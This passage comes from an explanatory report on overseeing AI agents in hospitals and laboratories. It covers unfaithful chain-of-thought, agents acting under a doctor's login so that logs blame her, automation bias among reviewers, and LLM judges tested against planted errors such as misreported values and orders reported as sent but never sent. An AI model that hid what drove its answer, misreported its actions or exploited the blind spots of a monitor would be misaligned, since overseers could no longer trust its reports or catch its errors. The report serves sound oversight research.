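*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) showed that a model's written reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer. Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better or worse, but an investigator can't assume that a written explanation is complete.

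The reasoning is still worth keeping as a clue. If the agent wrote that Maria Lopez's potassium was 0.5, the investigator can check that number first. To test whether it caused the overdose, the investigator can run the agent again with the same input, then change only the potassium value and compare the doses. She needs several runs of each version because the agent may act differently even when the input is the same.

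This test requires the exact input and model version. If the vendor has withdrawn that version, the hospital can only test a similar one, which may not make the same mistake. A hospital could ask vendors to keep old versions available for investigations for an agreed period.

### Agents the hospital doesn't know about

A record-keeping system is of little use if some agents operate outside it. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios article, describes a survey of 250 security and AI officials in healthcare, 72% of whom reported that AI tools or agents were being deployed without formal approval from the IT department.

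The figure includes AI tools that can't act on their own, and it doesn't mean that 72% of agents are unapproved. The survey was also done for Imprivata, which sells digital security to hospitals and so benefits if they worry about this problem.

The article also describes a real case from Ontario in 2024, in which a meeting assistant from the company Otter joined a meeting of hospital doctors through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. The email exposed the problem, which the hospital might not have noticed if the assistant had only stored the transcript on an outside server.

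An unapproved agent can also make the hospital's own records misleading. If a doctor gives an agent her password so that it can work through her messages, the record system logs everything the agent does under her name. If the agent then orders the wrong dose, an investigator will conclude that she made the mistake, and a hash chain won't show that the agent did.

Hospitals can make this less likely by giving each approved agent its own account and linking it to the person it works for. Imprivata's chief medical officer, Sean Kelly, suggests credentials that let an agent do one task for a limited time. Hospitals can also look for activity no person could manage, such as an account that opens 400 charts in ten minutes. A slower agent would escape that check, so staff also need an approved tool good enough that they won't bring their own.

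## Review by people and by other models

Most of the safeguards described so far rely on a reviewer, such as a clinician who signs the order, a chemist who approves the reaction, or a second model that reads the first one's work. To catch an error, the reviewer needs evidence that would reveal it, time to look at that evidence, the competence to interpret it, and the power to refuse.

### Three people checking an agent's work

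| | Clinician signing an order | Scientist after an overnight run | Operator watching a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | The patient's identity, the test result with its time, current medicines | Raw instrument data, including failed runs | A clear view of the scene and the robot's next step |
| Time available | Perhaps a minute per order | Hours, but for many results at once | Often less than a second |
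| Competence needed | Knowledge of the drug and the patient | Knowledge of the reaction and the instrument | Ability to spot a hazard and to predict what a stop will do |
| What a refusal achieves | The order never reaches the patient | The finding goes no further, but the samples are gone | The movement stops, if the operator reacts in time |

Missing information is the hardest kind of error to notice, because nothing on the screen looks wrong. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* makes this point about AI summaries of patients' charts and suggests that physicians may need access to the source data to verify the summaries.

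Careful checking can take longer than the task itself. In *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2026), an oncologist spent 15 hours and 45 minutes looking for errors in ten AI responses, or about 95 minutes each. This was a detailed error analysis, and an ordinary review would be faster, but no ward could spend even a quarter of that time on each order. A laboratory scientist who spent five minutes on each of the 120 results from PoLARIS's 12-hour run would likewise need ten hours to read them all.

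A reviewer's competence matters, as a small example from an emergency department shows. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who edited that draft removed the false statement, but the least experienced one left it in.

Clinicians want the power to refuse an AI's prescriptions. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a survey of people who prescribe drugs, found very low support in every drug category for letting AI prescribe without a clinician's sign-off. This preference doesn't show how well clinicians would use that power.

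### Physicians who receive wrong advice

Several trials have tested human review by giving physicians AI advice that was sometimes wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with passages from its sources. They judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could change their own answer.

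The assistant raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, however, the physician was initially right and the assistant was wrong. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 17 of these cases (35%).

Most of these mistakes happened when the evidence seemed convincing. The physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the passages supported the assistant's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. A passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without showing that the answer is correct.

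These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't control which passages seemed convincing. Physicians who already found the answer plausible may have been more willing to see support for it. Still, the result is a problem for any design that relies on showing clinicians a source. For a potassium order, the laboratory result is much better evidence than a textbook passage about low potassium, because the clinician can check the number and the date directly.

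Training doesn't stop physicians from being misled by AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the physicians, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. This group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered suggestions. If the errors affected only those three cases, the average score on them was about 62%.

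The trial measured the quality of the physicians' reasoning, so it doesn't show how many wrong suggestions they accepted. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the errors may have been larger.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

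A trial with pathologists was more reassuring. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the investigators counted 12 in which a pathologist adopted its error and the diagnosis became less accurate as a result. This result is hard to compare with that of the mammogram experiment, which used deliberately wrong suggestions. The pathology model made its own mistakes, many of them perhaps on slides that pathologists would also have misread without it.

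Evidence from everyday practice is less direct. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that physicians left 143 of 960 AI-drafted notes unchanged, though some may have needed no changes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found that the notes of physicians who received a chatbot's report couldn't be reliably distinguished from those of physicians who didn't, which suggests that those who received it weren't copying from it. The trial didn't plant errors in the reports, so it can't show how physicians would have handled a wrong one.

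### Operators and scientists

Research on people who supervise machines began long before language models. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which covered aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed over-reliance to people having limited attention and giving less of it to a machine that seems to be working.

Self-driving cars are a closer comparison for robots. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and that the safety operator had been looking at her phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

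An operator who is paying attention may still react too late to prevent an accident. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a 2019 analysis of 129 studies, found that drivers took between two and three seconds on average to take back control. Many household accidents develop within one second, and a remote operator also has to wait for the video to arrive. An operator is therefore more useful before a movement starts, when she can compare the robot's next step with the scene.

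For scientists, the nearest equivalent to planted medical errors is a test of peer review. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter and colleagues put nine major errors into each of three medical papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the journal BMJ. On average, the reviewers found roughly three of the nine, and a short training course made little difference. The study shows how much experts can miss when they read a finished account of someone else's work, though it isn't evidence of over-reliance on AI, because people had written the papers.

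Scientists can also miss an error before a run, as the chemists did with the incompatible ingredients in the 384 experiments by Google and Molecule.one. The researchers who rejected two agents' papers were much better able to spot errors because they had already studied the same questions.

After an overnight run, a scientist could save time by looking first at control samples, whose correct results she already knows. Suppose every tenth well on a plate contains the same reference dye. If its reading drifts by 8% during the night, she knows the neighbouring results are suspect without studying each one. Controls wouldn't reveal a badly chosen question or a mislabelled reagent that affects only the other wells.

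### Planting errors in an agent's runs

A model can read every run at any hour, so developers increasingly use LLM judges as reviewers. In a study published in November 2026, Ghafouri planted eight types of clinical error to test how well such judges work.

She began with runs by two open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on the 300 tasks of *MedAgentBench* and 15 more about replacing potassium or magnesium. She kept the runs that passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter program that checked the individual steps. Where no suitable run was available, especially for medication orders, she used a scripted one. This gave her 193 correct runs, 56 of them scripted.

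From these she made 416 faulty copies with one error each, and 60 copies with harmless changes, such as fields in a different order. Six open-weight judges, with 8 billion to 120 billion parameters, then assessed each run separately under eight combinations of information and instructions, which produced 32,112 verdicts.

To avoid rewarding judges that flag everything, Ghafouri measured discrimination, the difference between how often a judge flags faulty runs and how often it flags the correct runs they came from:

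$$\Delta = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{faulty run}) - P(\text{flag} \mid \text{its correct original})$$

A judge that flags everything scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1. The table shows the average results when the judges' instructions were to examine each step:

| What the judge received | Discrimination if the error left the answer unchanged | Discrimination if the error changed the answer | Correct runs flagged |
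|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same, plus the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The same, plus the record's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

If an agent skips a blood test but gives the same final answer as in a run that included it, a judge that sees only the answer cannot tell the two runs apart, however capable it is. The judges still objected to many correct runs, flagging 56% of them when given a more general instruction.

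The judges also failed when the error did change the answer. If the agent reports a magnesium level of 1.8 and the record contains 1.2, a judge without the record has nothing to compare the 1.8 with. Giving the judges the record's responses to the agent's tool calls raised discrimination by 0.64 for misreported values like this one.

The agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it lowered discrimination for misreported values by 0.18, possibly because it sometimes repeated the false value and made the answer look consistent. A hospital could give a judge the tool calls and the record's responses but leave out the agent's explanation. It might also show clinicians the test result before the agent's reasons for proposing a drug order.

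Some judges noticed an error and still let it pass. In nine of the 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri examined, the judge wrote in the explanation that the reported value contradicted the record.

### Adding fixed rules

The program that checked the individual steps is a rule-based checker. It compares a run with fixed conditions, such as whether the agent used the right patient number and read the required test result before placing an order. The table compares it with the benchmark's grader and with a majority vote of the six judges, as percentages of planted errors caught:

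| Planted error | Runs | Grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Order contradicts the test result | 60 | 100 | 100 | 85 |
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 0 | 100 | 95 |
| Misreported value | 60 | 100 | 70 | 35 |
| Order reported but never sent | 60 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
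| Wrong clinical code | 60 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| All errors | 416 | 91 | 71 | 87 |

The grader accepted all 38 runs with a skipped check, even though it has the benchmark's reference answers. A hospital doesn't have such answers for a new order, and the checker and the judges work without them. The checker and the judges tend to miss different errors. For example, the checker had no rule for clinical codes, but the judges caught every wrong code. Together, the checker and the majority of judges caught 97% of the planted errors.

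Adding more judges helped much less, because they tended to make the same mistakes. All six together reached a discrimination of about 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best single judge. Medical training didn't make a judge safer. MedGemma, a model adapted for medicine, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the general-purpose Gemma 3 of the same size missed none.

The 97% is probably too optimistic for ordinary use. Ghafouri chose the errors and wrote the rules, and each run was a short task with only one error. Correct runs were included only if they passed the checker, so the test couldn't show how often the checker flags correct work. The judges didn't include frontier models, which might do better. Conclusions about the most dangerous errors are especially uncertain, because only 12 errors had the highest harm grade and no clinician had reviewed the grades.

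The checker did find errors that nobody had planted. It flagged nine of the 587 unaltered runs that the grader accepted. In all nine, the agent was right to place no order but had never looked up the test result that justified this decision.

### Why most warnings can be false

Even a good judge raises mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose a hospital's agent drafts 1,000 orders, of which 20 are wrong. With the record's responses but no reasoning, Ghafouri's judges flagged about 7% of correct runs and about 88% of runs whose error left the answer unchanged (0.81 + 0.07). At those rates:

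| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong orders | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Correct orders | 69 | 911 | 980 |
| All orders | 86 | 914 | 1,000 |

(The flagged orders add up to 86 before rounding.) Only about one warning in five is real. If $p$ is the share of orders that are wrong, $s$ the share of wrong orders that the judge flags, and $f$ the share of correct orders that it flags, the share of warnings that are real is

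$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)} = \frac{0.88 \times 0.02}{0.88 \times 0.02 + 0.07 \times 0.98} \approx 0.20$$

Ghafouri calculated that 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct if one run in 100 were faulty, and 63% if five were. A hospital therefore can't tell how useful a judge will be without knowing roughly how often its own agent makes mistakes. As the agent improves, a larger share of the judge's warnings will be false.

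### When the reviewers disagree

The example assumes that everyone agrees on which orders are wrong, but reviewers sometimes disagree about errors in clinical text. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), pairs of reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, assessed 117 answers with planted errors. They agreed on whether the error would change the diagnosis or treatment in 69.2% of cases. They agreed strongly that wrong doses could change it, but often disagreed about answers that were overconfident or contained some invented evidence.

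Physicians and LLM judges also report different kinds of problems. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), physicians found errors in 57 of 100 AI-drafted messages to patients, while two versions of an LLM judge found errors in 43 and 36. The physicians reported more problems with clinical reasoning, and the judges reported about twice as many problems with communication and readability as the physicians did.

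A reviewing model's instructions can greatly change its results. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) counted errors in notes written by three commercial AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a draft for the clinician to sign. Some models proposed possible errors, and other models reviewed them. When the team changed only the reviewing model's instructions, the share of proposed errors it confirmed went from 9.3% to 79.0%.

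In Ghafouri's study, changing the instructions changed the judges' discrimination by at most 0.10. Her judges had to find a definite error, such as a wrong patient number, while Fox and colleagues asked whether possible flaws in a note were real and could be defended. A vendor's claim that a judge found errors in only 5% of notes therefore means little unless the vendor also publishes the judge's instructions.

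AI agents can introduce new errors when they correct old ones. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) examined AI systems that worked through medical cases step by step. Runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis often included a potentially unsafe decision along the way. When the systems received corrections, they repaired errors but also introduced new unsafe elements. A clinician who rejects an agent's draft therefore needs to check the whole rewrite, including the parts that were right the first time.

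### Does a human in the loop make a system safe?

The usual argument for human review is that an agent can't do much harm if a competent person must approve its actions. Some evidence supports this. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation tools, cites a study in which human review of speech recognition notes reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians used AI recommendations selectively and made very few harmful changes. One rejected advice to start a thyroid drug before a confirmatory test.

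A person and a model together aren't necessarily better than the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises randomised trials in which physicians using GPT-4 or a similar assistant did not automatically outperform the AI alone. If a reviewer usually accepts good advice but sometimes wrongly overrules it, her review may add delay but little safety. It can also make others think the advice has been checked more reliably than it has.

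A more careful argument is that review works when it is selective and the reviewer has the evidence. A second trial of physicians trained in AI, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, supports the point about selectivity. Its 72 participants assessed six cases, again with deliberate errors in three of the AI's suggestions. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each suggestion, based on ratings by three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show how much the traffic light contributed. The light would also be green for a wrong answer if all three models shared ChatGPT's mistake.

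Selective review also has to make up for the errors the judge misses by catching more of the ones it flags. In the example with 1,000 orders, suppose a clinician has 1,000 minutes. If she reads every order, she has one minute for each. Assume that at this pace she catches 60% of the 20 errors, so eight get through. If she reads only the 86 flagged orders, she has almost 12 minutes for each. If she then catches 90% of the errors among them, about four get through, including the two that the judge missed.

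If the false alarms make the clinician careless and she catches only half of the flagged errors, about 11 errors get through, which is worse than reading everything quickly. Selective review is better only if she catches at least 68% of the flagged errors. The percentages for the clinician are invented, but a hospital could measure its own.

The evidence also has to be easy to check. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify, and explanations don't consistently prevent this. A flag should therefore show the exact conflict, such as "order for 300, dosing rule gives 30", with the test result beside it. A flag reading only "possible dosing problem" would leave the clinician to search for the mistake, and a persuasive explanation from the agent might convince her there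 isn't one.

Even when other review is selective, a person must still approve every action that could seriously hurt someone. The hospital or laboratory has to limit how many of these requests each reviewer handles, because more requests leave less time for each one.

Hospitals could test whether their reviewers catch errors by copying a method from airport security. Airports sometimes insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of luggage to see whether the screener notices. A hospital could add a few wrong orders for fictional patients to the signing queue, with software that prevents them from reaching the pharmacy. If clinicians approved six of 20, the hospital could estimate that they miss about 30% of such errors, though with so few orders the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. The test orders would need to resemble the agent's real mistakes, including omissions,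 because clinicians could catch obvious overdoses and still overlook a missing prescription.
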